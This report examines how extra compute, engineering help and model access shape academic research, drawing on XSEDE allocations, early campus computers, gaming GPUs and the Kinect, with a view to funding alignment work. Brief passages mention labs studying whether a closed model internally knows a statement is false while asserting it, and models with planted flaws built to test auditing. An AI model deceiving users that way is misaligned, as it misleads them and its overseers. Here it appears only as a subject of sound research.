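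The *oversight laboratory* wants to test whether a weak model can supervise stronger ones on long programming tasks. It has 60,000 GPU-hours a year on a university cluster and uses 25,000. Two students have spent four months on software to run hundreds of models at once, but it keeps crashing. The laboratory needs an experienced engineer for about eight months, and more GPU-hours would only add to the 35,000 it leaves unused. Cash would work if the university let the laboratory pay a competitive salary. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* lists university rules on hiring and engineers' wages among the common obstacles, so the funder may do better to employ the engineer and lend her out. AI coding agents might also do some of the work, so it would be worth trying them for a month before anyone hires an engineer.

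The *deception laboratory* wants to know whether a company's newest closed model internally represents a statement as false while asserting it to a user. It has enough GPUs and a good engineer, but it cannot see the model's activations. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that interpretability research often needs a model's weights. The funder should first ask whether an open-weight model would do. It probably would if the question is about language models in general, and the laboratory could begin now. If the question is about this particular model, the laboratory needs access that only the company can give.

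The laboratory should then specify the access it needs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes grey-box access, which gives outsiders some internal information and lets them fine-tune the model, from white-box access, which gives them all of its activations. Grey-box access might be enough here if it covered the right activations. API credits would buy more of the model's answers, which the laboratory can already get.

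| Laboratory | 20,000 GPU-hours | An engineer for eight months | Access to the closed model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Starts the new project | Speeds up present work | Little use |
| Oversight | Adds to unused hours | Starts the new project | Little use |
| Deception | Enlarges present experiments | Improves present tools | Starts the new project |

Policy can follow the same logic on a larger scale. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research on making AI reliable and secure, treats a lack of talent and a lack of model access as separate reasons why such research goes undone. It proposes scholarships and training to address the first, and suggests that companies waive the cost of using their models to address the second.

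The diagnosis identifies the support that would start new work, but the work is on alignment only because these laboratories had alignment projects waiting.

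## What happened when scientists were given more computing time

Surveys miss researchers who have already adapted to a lack of compute, and comparing well-equipped researchers with everybody else doesn't isolate the effect of compute. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) links the combination of AI and supercomputing to novel, high-impact work in nearly every discipline. But access to both is concentrated in a few countries, elite institutions and private firms, whose researchers might have done such work anyway. Hao and colleagues found that GPU power rises with national funding, which presumably pays for staff as well.

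Two studies of American academics give better evidence, because they use changes in computing time that the academics' plans did not cause. One studies a programme that used a formula to cut every request for supercomputer time, and the other studies the arrival of the first computers on university campuses.

### How XSEDE rationed its supercomputers

The XSEDE programme gave researchers time on a network of supercomputers across the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, paid $257 million for it, and ACCESS replaced it in 2022. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) uses the way XSEDE allocated this time to estimate how additional computing time affects a researcher's work.

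Researchers applied in quarterly rounds and had to show, usually with test runs, how much time their code needed. A committee of about 60 computational scientists recommended an amount for each project. The reviewers had to judge only what the project required, and they learned the total demand and supply only after finishing their individual reviews. Staff then moved some of the work from crowded machines to similar ones with spare time. If the recommendations still added up to more than XSEDE had, a formula cut them:

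Award = [(1 − G) × Rn + (1 − G) × F × Ro] × Size(R, S)

R is the committee's recommendation. Rn is the part that NSF funding supports, and Ro is the rest. F gives priority to NSF-funded work, and Size is a scaling factor that cuts small awards less than large ones. G is the general cut, which a solver sets so that the awards fit the available computing time.

A hypothetical project has a recommendation of 10 million hours, half of it for NSF-funded work, with F at 0.8 and a size factor of 1. In a busy quarter, G might be 0.2, and the project would get (0.8 × 5) + (0.8 × 0.8 × 5) = 7.2 million hours. In a quieter quarter, with G at 0.05, it would get 8.55 million. The same project gets less in the busy quarter only because other people asked for more.

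Most funders give more to projects they expect to succeed, which makes it hard to tell the effect of the award from the quality of the project. XSEDE's formula avoids much of this problem, since it uses only the recommendation and the share of NSF funding, and Boudou and McKeon could control for both. Their main regression was

ln(papers) = a + b × share allocated + c × ln(recommendation) + d × NSF share of funding + field and year effects + error

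where the share allocated is the award divided by the recommendation. The field and year effects restrict the comparison to projects in the same field that began in the same year. The coefficient b then estimates how much more a project publishes when it gets more of what it needed.

Boudou and McKeon had data on 1,063 projects from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 711 had usable allocation figures and could be linked to at least one paper. The estimate for the number of papers uses only 523, because projects could only be compared with others in the same field and starting year, and the rest had no counterpart. The average project published 6.4 papers and received about 90% of the computing time recommended for it. A tenth of the projects received 59% or less, while at least a quarter received the full amount. The share did not depend on the lead researcher's seniority, type of university, or earlier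 papers and citations, which supports the claim that the cuts were close to random after controls.

### More papers, but fewer than the headline suggests

Boudou and McKeon's main result is that a 10% increase in allocation led to 15% more papers. The ratio of these percentages, called an elasticity, would be 1.5. An elasticity above one means that an extra hour produces more than the average hour does. This can happen within a single project, since half a simulation may be worthless, but it would be surprising across hundreds of projects, because researchers can rearrange their plans when they get less time than they hoped for.

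The regression implies a lower elasticity. The estimate of b is 0.902, with a standard error of 0.258, so ten more percentage points of the recommendation raise the logarithm of papers by 0.0902, which means 9.4% more papers. The headline figure is at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 4% to 15%. Boudou and McKeon seem to have calculated the effect of 100 percentage points, an increase of 146%, and divided it by ten, which overstates the effect because percentages compound. This would also explain why they report 60% more papers when the share rises from 59% to 100%, while their coefficient implies about 45%.

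They also ran a version with the logarithm of the hours awarded, which gives the elasticity directly. The estimate is 0.611, with a standard error of 0.184, which is much easier to believe than an elasticity above one. It means that 10% more computing time led to about 6% more papers.

For the average project, ten percentage points amounted to about 4.2 million core-hours (hours on one processor core) and brought about 0.6 of a paper. That is roughly seven million core-hours for each additional paper, though a few enormous projects raise the average and most researchers needed far less.

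Even the corrected estimate could be too high, because Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers reported to it. A researcher whose award fell short might have run the remaining jobs on a university cluster and written a paper that never mentions XSEDE. The count would fall even though she published as much as before. Boudou and McKeon argue that few researchers had such an alternative, and users they interviewed described university clusters as too small for their work.

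Renewals are another possible source of error. Researchers could apply for more time in later quarters if they had made some progress, and the study adds all of a project's awards together. After XSEDE gained several new machines in 2021, it could grant nearly all the time the committee recommended. For example, two projects might start in 2018 and receive 70% of their recommended time each year through 2020. One stops after two years. The other keeps producing papers, renews through 2022 and receives 100% in 2021 and 2022, which brings its overall share to 82%. The second project has both a larger share and more papers, but it got the larger share because it was productive enough to continue.

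Controlling for the total recommendation removes some of this distortion, because projects with more renewals have larger totals. Boudou and McKeon also point out a bias in the other direction. If the committee recommended more time for projects that had already published, the formula cut those larger recommendations more heavily and gave productive projects a lower share. It isn't clear which error is larger.

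The figures may still change, since Boudou (2026) lists the paper as under revision for *Organization Science*. A later version, a chapter of McKeon's 2026 dissertation, *Technology commercialization, competition, and the direction of innovation*, reaches the same conclusions about papers and topics. That version treats the loss of citations as a disadvantage of working at the frontier.

### Where the extra time went

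To track topics, Boudou and McKeon used a database that extracts "concepts", or key phrases, from each paper's abstract. They measured how often other XSEDE researchers had used a paper's concepts, when those concepts first appeared in XSEDE papers, how many were new to the researcher, and how many the paper contained. For each project, they looked at the average paper and the most extreme ones.

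| Outcome | Average paper | Most extreme paper |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its concepts by other researchers | −6.5% (−11.5 to −1.3) | Least used: −16.3% (−23.7 to −8.2) |
| Age of its concepts | 1.5 months newer (−2 to 5) | Newest: 5 months newer (−0.1 to 10) |
| Share of concepts new to the researcher | +0.7 points (−0.5 to 1.8) | Most exploratory: +1.2 points (0.2 to 2.2) |
| Number of concepts | +4.3% (0.9 to 7.8) | Broadest: +6.7% (3.1 to 10.4) |
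| Journal quality | −0.5% (−2.1 to 1.0) | Lowest: −0.9% (−2.2 to 0.3) |
| Citations | −2.4% (−6.5 to 1.8) | Least cited: −5.9% (−9.8 to −1.8) |

*Effect of receiving 10 percentage points more of the recommended time, with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Boudou and McKeon's coefficients. Concepts count as new to the researcher if she had not used them in the two years before joining XSEDE.*

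With more computing time, researchers' average paper was broader and on a less popular topic. The other changes were weaker. Only the most exploratory papers had significantly more concepts that were new to their authors, and that rise was from a base of 88%. Boudou and McKeon estimate that a 100-percentage-point increase shifted papers toward concepts about four years newer, or five months for a ten-point increase, but the interval just includes zero. Citations fell only for each project's least-cited paper.

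Projects with more time also published more papers, which complicates the results for extreme papers. The more papers a project publishes, the less popular its least popular paper and the less cited its least cited one will tend to be, just as the lowest of ten dice rolls tends to be lower than the lowest of five. The number of papers doesn't explain everything in the table, since the average popularity of the topics also fell. But it could well explain the fall in citations for the least cited papers, because citations didn't change significantly for either the average paper or the most cited one.

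Boudou and McKeon acknowledge that the extra computing time may only have revealed priorities that researchers already had. A researcher with time for three projects might do the three safest, and with time for four she might add an unusual one she has wanted to try for years. Her publications would then move toward unusual topics even though her ranking of the topics stayed the same.

### The first computers on campus

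XSEDE's users already had computers and received somewhat more or less time on them. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, a 2026 draft by Aldighieri and Malpassi, studies a much larger change, the arrival of digital computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970.

Few universities could afford a computer at first. The UNIVAC I, an early commercial machine, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million today. Much of the money came from manufacturers' gifts, dedicated fundraising and NSF grants for equipment, so similar universities got similar machines years apart. New York University had a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer.

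Researchers had to be on campus to make much use of a computer. Several universities could send work to a centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, but according to records from Oregon State, outside institutions had less than an hour a day to send data, and academics had to travel to Los Angeles to correct their programs. About half of the machines on their own campuses were in shared centres open to the whole university, and the NSF required this access as a condition of its support. A mainframe was therefore general-purpose compute that researchers could use for any topic suited to it.

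Aldighieri and Malpassi had to separate the effect of the computers from everything else happening in American science, which was growing quickly. They first identified the subfields with most to gain from computers. For each subfield, they measured how many papers from 1940 to 1944, before digital computers existed, contained phrases such as "computed by hand", "desk calculator" or "least squares". Within each broad domain, such as the physical sciences, they called subfields above the median "exposed". This measure predicts later computer use well. It accounts for 72% of the variation across 26 fields in how many papers mentioned computers in the early 1960s, and 36% across 252 subfields.

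They then made three comparisons at once, which is why economists call the method a triple difference. They compared years before and after a computer arrived, exposed subfields with unexposed ones, and universities that had a computer with universities still waiting for one. Invented growth figures for a ten-year period show how it works:

| University | Growth in exposed subfields | Growth in unexposed subfields | Gap |
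|---|---|---|---|
| Has had a computer for ten years | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Does not have one yet | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the gaps, 15 points. If the first university had received a large general grant at the same time as its computer, both kinds of subfield would have grown and the gap would have stayed the same. If exposed subjects were booming across the country, the gap would have widened at both universities. Extra money or new staff for the exposed subjects at one university could still bias the estimate if they came at about the same time as the computer. Cold War funding for physics might sometimes have done this, and Aldighieri and Malpassi accept that they can't rule it out entirely.

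Ten years after the computer arrived, the number of papers published in exposed subfields had risen relative to unexposed ones by about 15% in the physical sciences and 10% in the social sciences. Citations per paper rose by about 22% in the physical sciences and 32% in the social sciences. The results for life and health sciences are too noisy to interpret, which makes sense because hand calculation in the 1940s was a poor guide to which of those subjects would take up computers.

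A triple difference measures only the gap between subjects, not whether exposed subjects grew or others shrank. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also estimated the effect on each subfield separately, comparing universities that had a computer with those that did not. After a computer arrived, subfields near the top of the range for hand calculation published about 31% more, and those near the bottom about 17% more. The researchers found no sign that the exposed subjects grew at the expense of the others. But unlike the triple difference, these estimates don't control for university-wide grants, and some of the 17% may be growth that would have happened without a computer.

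Methods changed as well as subjects. Aldighieri and Malpassi used a language model to label about 177,000 papers by type of research, then trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. After a university received a computer, methods and simulation papers made up a larger share of its output. The share of theory papers also rose, though that estimate is imprecise. The share of empirical papers fell, even though their number kept rising. This evidence also comes from comparing whole universities, so it is less secure than the triple difference, but there is no obvious reason why a general grant would increase simulation more than laboratory work.

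### Problems that were waiting for a computer

Aldighieri and Malpassi attribute these results to latent demand for computation, meaning that researchers had understood certain problems for years and knew roughly how to solve them but could not do the arithmetic. Their clearest example is weather forecasting. Lewis Fry Richardson published a scheme for calculating the weather in 1922, but it stayed impractical until Jule Charney and colleagues ran such a calculation on a computer in 1950.

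Several findings fit this explanation. The gains were largest where people had done the most calculation by hand. They also came within years, and would probably have taken longer if researchers had first had to think of questions for the computer. In papers that mentioned computers, the oldest reference was on average 1.3 years older than in comparable papers, and these papers drew more on work that others had long neglected. This comparison between papers is only a correlation, and the scientists who took up computers early were already more successful than their colleagues.

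The study's design somewhat favours the latent-demand explanation. It sorts subjects by how much calculation they involved before 1945, so it is good at detecting growth in old problems and poor at detecting problems that computers created. A topic that nobody had thought of in 1944 could not count as exposed on its own. The study gives strong evidence that latent demand mattered, but it can't show how much of the new work answered old questions.

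XSEDE fits the same account reasonably well. There was latent demand, since every applicant had a tested project that needed more computing time than she could get elsewhere. The main difference is that mainframes moved research toward the subjects with the most arithmetic to do, while XSEDE's users were all in computational research already, and extra time let them study a wider range of topics within that field.

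### What this means for steering researchers

These studies give little reason to expect that free compute would by itself draw academics to alignment. Researchers used general-purpose compute on problems that already needed it, and under XSEDE it spread them across less popular topics instead of concentrating them on one.

Nobody in either study tried to move researchers toward a chosen topic, so the studies cannot show how well that would work. XSEDE came closest by giving priority to NSF-funded projects, but this favoured projects by funder rather than by subject.

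The scattering might even take people away from alignment. Xue and colleagues found that safety research has grown quickly, so it may no longer be the kind of neglected topic that extra compute helps. Neglected questions within alignment could still benefit.

Latent demand suggests where compute would have the most effect. Aldighieri and Malpassi could predict which subjects would use a mainframe from how much their researchers already calculated by hand. A funder could similarly look for alignment projects that work on small models and need more GPUs to go further. Suppose 100 laboratories have 200 projects waiting for compute, and ten of these are on alignment. If the funder gives compute to all the laboratories and they take up their projects in no particular order, about 5% of it will go to alignment. If it gives compute only to the laboratories with those ten projects, the share could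 be many times higher, even if the funder doesn't restrict which topics they use it for.

That approach would speed up alignment work that people already want to do, but it would do much less to attract researchers who have no alignment project in mind. If few alignment projects are waiting for compute, what's missing is ideas or interested people, and more GPUs will mostly go to other subjects.

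The studies also suggest that compute changes how people work on a topic. Universities with new computers shifted toward simulation and computational methods. Alignment researchers who receive a lot of GPU time may turn to large experiments and away from theory or studies with human participants. A funder should decide in advance whether it wants this shift.

### How far machine learning laboratories resemble these cases

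XSEDE's users had much in common with academics in machine learning. About 94% worked at universities, and they relied on shared machines because their projects had outgrown local ones. But their most common fields were materials research, biophysics and materials engineering, and computer science was not among the top fifteen. Most of the computing ran on ordinary processors. Among the ten most heavily used systems, the two labelled as GPU systems provided only about 6% of the total.

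The XSEDE shortage was also much smaller than the one some machine learning researchers face. The average XSEDE project received about a tenth less computing time than the committee thought it needed. An academic who wants to train a very large model on four GPUs is short by a factor of thousands, so a tenth more would make no difference. The XSEDE estimates apply best to a laboratory that can already run its project and would use extra computing time to run more of it.

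Machine learning researchers also have more ways around a compute shortage. They can often test an idea on a smaller model, rent GPUs by the hour or send prompts to a model that a company runs, whereas some of XSEDE's large simulations could run in only one place. Free compute probably matters less to people with these alternatives. XSEDE dealt only with people who had chosen computational science and had code ready to run, so its records, like the surveys, leave out researchers who had given up on such work.

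The early campuses are a closer match for a department that has almost no GPUs and is about to get a cluster, because it too would go from very little computing to a useful amount, on machines open to everyone. However, a researcher in such a department can already use computers elsewhere, which a researcher in 1955 could hardly do. A new cluster should therefore have a smaller effect than a first mainframe did, unless she cannot afford to rent computing time.

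Scientists whose university was getting its first mainframe also had more unsolved problems waiting for compute than machine learning academics do now. Nobody else had solved the problems those scientists had been saving up. In machine learning, companies have had both the compute and strong reasons to work through the questions that compute alone could answer. What remains for academics may be whatever companies ignored, including some alignment research with no commercial use, and this remaining work may never have been short of compute.

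Many alignment questions are also too new for a long backlog to have formed. Richardson's forecasting scheme waited 28 years for a computer, but nobody could study deception in capable language models until such models existed. In a new area, the tool may have to prompt new questions, as Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap motion sensor for video games, could do for researchers who had never worked with such equipment.

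## How cheap gaming hardware changed research topics

Microsoft made the Kinect for video game players, and Nvidia made graphics cards for the same customers. Academics could buy both in ordinary shops without going through a grant committee, and no funder was steering them toward a particular topic. Motion sensing then gained many newcomers, and deep learning took over most of AI. The Kinect's effect is easier to measure because researchers didn't expect it, whereas GPUs had been improving for years before the field turned to deep learning, and several other things changed over the same period.

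### Why graphics cards suit neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the total. If x is the list of inputs to a layer and W is a table of weights with one row per unit, the layer's output is f(Wx), and most of the computation is multiplying W by x.

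In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained several networks to read digits. The first layer of their best network had 2,500 units, each connected to all 784 pixels of the image. That layer needs 2,500 × 784 = 1.96 million multiplications per image, and none depends on the result of another.

Drawing a video game is similar to running a deep network, since both repeat the same calculation many times. For a game, the graphics card (GPU) repeats it for a huge number of pixels. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) explains that an ordinary processor (CPU) is good at long sequences of operations, whereas a GPU applies the same operation to many numbers at once. CPUs also fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which the big weight tables of deep networks quickly filled, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker,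 2020).

Networks for images are usually convolutional. They slide small filters across the picture and multiply each filter by each patch it passes over, instead of connecting every unit to every pixel. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) rearranged this calculation into a multiplication of two large matrices, which suits a GPU.

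The cards were awkward to program, though. Until 2007, researchers had to write their calculations as drawing tasks and store their tables of numbers as textures, the images that games wrap around objects. Nvidia then released CUDA, a programming language much like the widely used language C, which let researchers write fairly ordinary code for the cards. Rella attributes this change to growing demand from scientists in general.

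### From three times faster to fifty

The first gains were small. In *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained and ran a two-layer network on a GPU a little over three times as fast as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. They used GPUs because dedicated machine learning hardware tended to fail through "cost, obsolescence, and poor software", while every PC by then had a GPU. They chose neural networks after ruling out support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods, which needed too much memory access.

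After CUDA, researchers reported much larger gains. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, sped up training about a hundredfold. Cireşan and colleagues got a fortyfold gain from one GTX 280, a gaming card, and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) puts the advantage of the next cards above fifty. (These multiples depend on how well somebody wrote the CPU program. Cireşan and colleagues noted that special CPU instructions could at best make it four times faster, so a fortyfold gap might shrink to ten against a better-tuned rival.)

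Earlier researchers had found that plain deep networks trained with back-propagation did not seem to work. Back-propagation is a decades-old method that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Cireşan and colleagues used a graphics card to test whether such networks failed or just needed more training time. Their best digit network took 114.5 hours to train, nearly five days. At a fortieth of the speed, it would have taken more than six months. It misread only 35 of 10,000 test digits, a better result than any published before.

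Fast cards also made it practical to repeat an experiment many times. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) used a desktop computer with two GTX 480 and two GTX 580 cards. In one set of tests, they trained a network 250 times under four conditions. Based on their timings, this would have taken about 590 hours of computing, or six days across four cards, if each run made five passes through the data. Identical networks with different starting weights had error rates from 1.72% to 3.69%, a range that one run could not have shown.

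A GTX 580 graphics card sold for about $500 when it came out in late 2010. Alex Krizhevsky and his two colleagues used two of these cards for five to six days to train the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Each card had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second, so at 30% utilisation, training took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 used about a billion times as much.

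### Whether the cards caused the turn to deep learning

Hooker argues that the lack of a suitable chip was the main reason deep learning took so long to catch on. Back-propagation dates from the 1960s, and researchers had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but the field took decades longer to accept deep networks. She cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats, which another team managed a year later with a few GPUs. Google evidently didn't need gaming cards, but hardly any university could have done such work without them. Without the cards, deep learning would probably still have arrived, but academics would have joined much later.

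Cheap gaming cards alone don't explain when researchers turned to deep learning. CUDA came out in 2007, and in 2011 a group of GPU-trained networks won a traffic-sign contest with half the error rate of human test subjects and a sixth that of the best non-neural method, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field's history. Yet most researchers turned to deep learning only after ImageNet. Ahmed and Wahed also tested whether who published at AI conferences changed in 2009, two years after CUDA, and found no change.

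The lack of a dataset like ImageNet accounts for some of this delay. The digit benchmark had 60,000 training images, and a sceptic could easily doubt that success on it would carry over to photographs. The ImageNet contest began in 2010 with more than a million labelled photographs, enough to train a much larger network. But entrants in 2010 and 2011 had the same photographs, and the winners used other methods. The dataset therefore explains why the breakthrough could not have come in 2008, but not why a neural network made it.

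Better training methods are another possible explanation. From 2006, researchers had some success with pre-training each layer separately before training the whole network. Cireşan and colleagues beat those results without pre-training, and suggested that hardware progress might matter more than algorithmic progress. But extra data also helped them, because they stretched and rotated the training digits to get an almost endless supply of new examples. Krizhevsky's team also used newer techniques, such as switching off random units during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. These probably helped on ImageNet, and may be part of the reason the result came in 2012 rather than 2010, when similar cards were already on sale.

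Shared software did little for the pioneers, who mostly wrote their own. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, a report on a University of Toronto website, reports finding no existing code for the kind of convolution it needed, and mentions a much faster version in California only from hearsay. Shared software mattered more after 2012, because Krizhevsky's team published its code and newcomers no longer had to learn to program a graphics card first.

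The last factor is how persuasive the result was. A neural network had won by a wide margin in a contest that vision researchers already cared about, so a supervisor who had steered students away from neural networks in 2011 had good reason to reconsider. This best explains why researchers turned to neural networks so suddenly. But the team needed the data and the gaming cards to get the result, so the explanations are compatible.

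Under the rule for choosing a topic, gaming cards lowered a researcher's cost of working on deep learning, and the 2012 result later raised its value to her. Access was already cheap between 2007 and 2011, but few researchers moved to the field. After 2012 they had a reason to move, and many could start with a card that cost less than a conference trip. Cheap access seems to have been nearly necessary for academics, but it was not enough to make them switch.

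Nvidia also gave some cards away. *Speeding Up Neural Networks for Large Scale Classification using WTA Hashing* (2015) acknowledges support from the company's hardware grant programme and a Spanish ministry. There seems to be no published study of whether such gifts changed anyone's research topic. Researchers who ask for a graphics card presumably already have a use for it, so counting the papers that acknowledge Nvidia would not answer the question.

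### The hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She argues that the winner from the 1960s to the mid-1980s was symbolic AI, which tried to reproduce human reasoning with explicit rules. LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn, handled logic well but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Deep networks won next because they suited hardware developed for video games.

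What Steinkraus and colleagues did in 2005 fits her account. They ruled out support vector machines, then among the leading methods for reading digits, because of how the GPU handled memory, not because neural networks learned better. As graphics cards improved, neural networks became fifty times faster to train, while methods that made poor use of a GPU gained much less.

Her modern example is the capsule network, a design meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks such as trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. A researcher with a free GPU allowance therefore has a reason to drop capsule networks whatever their merits.

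The theory is hard to test because, as Hooker concedes, it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her examples are also mostly ideas that eventually won, since ideas that failed for good leave little record. Critics could reply that running well on cheap parallel chips is an advantage and not luck, or that chip-makers follow researchers, so a good idea eventually gets the hardware it needs. Hooker accepts that hardware is catching up with neural networks, but a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Companies will pay that for an idea with an obvious market, but few new research ideas have one.

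Even if "lottery" is too strong a word, free GPUs are not neutral between topics.

### The Kinect

Microsoft launched the Kinect on 4 November 2010 as a $150 add-on for its Xbox console. The device tracked players' bodies in three dimensions, so they could control a game by moving. Researchers in motion sensing, a part of computer vision, had been doing this tracking with special cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000. They also had to write much of the software to clean up the images and follow movement, and the Kinect did a large share of that work for them.

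At first Microsoft did not want anyone to connect the device to other machines. When Adafruit, a maker of electronics kits, offered $1,000 for a program that did so, Microsoft threatened to work with law enforcement, and Adafruit doubled the prize. Héctor Martín, a Spanish undergraduate who didn't own an Xbox, won it a week after the launch and published his program. Within another ten days, Microsoft had dropped its objections.

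*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) treats this as a natural experiment, since hardly anyone in research had expected it. The study uses a database of papers in computer science and electrical engineering to compare the four years before the launch with the four years after. One group was 12,549 researchers who had already published on motion sensing, and the other was 9,590 established researchers who first did so after the launch.

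Furman and Teodoridis matched each group with other researchers who had a similar record before 2011 in output, number of co-authors and range of topics. They also matched newcomers on how closely their co-authors connected them to motion sensing. The estimated effect is the change in the group minus the change among its matches. Many researchers had no good match, and the published tables imply that only about 3,300 of the first group and 3,000 of the second remained. To track topics, they used an algorithm that sorted abstracts into about 50 topics a year by which words appeared together.

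| Yearly change relative to matched researchers | Already in motion sensing | Newcomers | Newcomers' other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics covered, counting repeats | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics covered | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New topics since the previous year, weighted by distance | +7% | +66% | +22% |
| New co-authors | +5% | +59% | +30% |

*Estimates from Furman and Teodoridis. The last column leaves out the newcomers' papers on motion sensing.*

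The work of researchers already in the field became slightly more varied, by about a third of a topic a year. One of them adapted his vision methods to diagnosing malaria. Those who had specialised most in motion sensing branched out most, so automating part of their work did not displace them. Newcomers apparently changed topics far more. One who had worked on sound waves, for example, began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants.

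The newcomers' figures are probably too high, because Furman and Teodoridis picked this group by what its members did after the launch. Suppose the Kinect had no effect at all, and each paper written after 2010 had a 3% chance of being about motion sensing. Somebody who wrote ten papers would have a 26% chance of counting as a newcomer, compared with 6% for somebody who wrote two. The group would fill up with people who happened to be having a productive few years, and they would seem to have gained from the device. Matching on earlier output doesn't prevent this. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers doesn't either, since productive people also write more about everything else. The first group's members qualified before the launch, so its 5–8% is the safer estimate of how much access to the device broadened people's topics.

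A simpler count avoids the problem too, though it has no comparison group. Among authors appearing in the database for the first time, about 1% published on motion sensing in each year from 2007 to 2010. The share then rose every year and reached 2.5% in 2014. The number of first-time authors publishing on motion sensing roughly doubled, from 1,502 in 2010 to 2,985 in 2014, while the number starting on other topics fell. New researchers can change topics easily, so it makes sense that they would respond strongly to a new tool.

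It is less clear which feature of the Kinect attracted researchers. The device was cheap, it saved them from writing difficult software, and it was famous, with eight million sold in two months. Furman and Teodoridis's earlier draft, *The Cost of Research Tools and the Direction of Innovation*, presented the Kinect's launch as a fall in the price of equipment. The published version emphasises the automation instead, partly because well-funded universities gained as well as poorer ones. Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of price, automation and fame. An established vision laboratory could already afford a $10,000 camera, but the price may have mattered a great deal to somebody from another field who was merely curious.

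### What made the shifts large

Low prices mattered partly because they let people own the equipment. To get time on a shared supercomputer, a researcher first has to describe a project and usually do some test runs. If she owns a $150 sensor or a $500 graphics card, she can try an idea over a weekend and drop it without explaining why to anyone. Cheap hardware can therefore reach people who don't have a project in mind yet, which compute grants rarely do.

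Both cases also involved shared tools and a well-known success. A free program for connecting the Kinect to a computer appeared within a week of its launch, and newcomers arrived the following year. Neural networks on GPUs had no famous result with public code until five years after CUDA. Because both shifts had all four factors, these cases can't show how much each contributed, but the slow years before 2012 suggest that a low price alone has little effect.

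Nobody planned this shift in research topics. Microsoft wanted to outdo Nintendo and Sony, gamers paid for most of the progress in graphics chips, and academics moved to whatever the hardware did well. A funder could imitate part of this by giving a free GPU to every doctoral student in machine learning. Some would no doubt try new topics, but a GPU would not steer them toward alignment. The Kinect drew people to motion sensing in particular because it was good for little else. The models with planted flaws that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built for testing auditing methods are closer to the Kinect in this respect than a graphics card is.

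## Choosing between money and support in kind

A laboratory that was about to buy a $500 graphics card gains no more from a free card than from $500 in cash, because either way it ends up with the card and an extra $500 to spend. A laboratory with no use for the card would rather have the money. Currie and Gahvari's *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (2008) explains the standard theory with the same two cases, using food stamps and free housing. If recipients can buy a good at the price the giver pays, a gift in kind is never worth more to them than its cost in cash, and it may be worth less.

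### When credits act like cash

Suppose a laboratory has $200,000 a year and always spends a quarter of its money on compute. If a funder gave it $40,000 in cash, it would spend $60,000 on compute and have $180,000 for everything else. If the funder gives it $40,000 in cloud credits instead, the laboratory adds $20,000 of its own money to get the same $60,000 of compute, and it still has $180,000 left. The credits are inframarginal, meaning that they are worth no more than the laboratory would have spent on compute if given their value in cash.

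With a gift of $100,000 in cash, the laboratory would have $300,000 and would spend $75,000 of it on compute. With the same amount in credits, it would have $100,000 of compute, which is $25,000 more than it would have chosen, leaving $25,000 less for salaries and other costs.

The dividing line is easy to work out. If B is the laboratory's own budget, s the share it likes to spend on compute and K the credits, the credits act like cash as long as

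K ≤ s × (B + K), or equivalently K ≤ s × B ÷ (1 − s)

Here the limit is 0.25 × $200,000 ÷ 0.75, or about $66,700. That is more than the present compute bill, because the gift makes the laboratory richer and it would spend some of any extra money on compute.

The laboratory's loss from the forced compute depends on its preferences. One simple assumption is that the value of its work equals compute^(1/4) × other spending^(3/4), which would lead it to spend a quarter of any unrestricted budget on compute. The last column of the table gives the amount of cash the laboratory would value as much as the credits.

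| Credits given | Compute it would choose with cash | Compute it gets with credits | Forced compute | Worth to the laboratory in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | about $95,000 |
| $300,000 | $125,000 | $300,000 | $175,000 | about $188,000 |

Very little is wasted when a gift is somewhat over the limit, but a lot is wasted when it is very large. Even the $100,000 gift of compute is partly a gift of money, because it frees the $50,000 that the laboratory had been spending on compute.

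Many academics have no budget for cloud computing, so credits are less like cash for them than for this laboratory. If a laboratory would spend only 2% of its money on cloud computing, credits above about $4,100 give it more compute than it would choose to buy. Such credits change what the laboratory does far more than cash would, but they are worth much less to it, and it may leave some unused.

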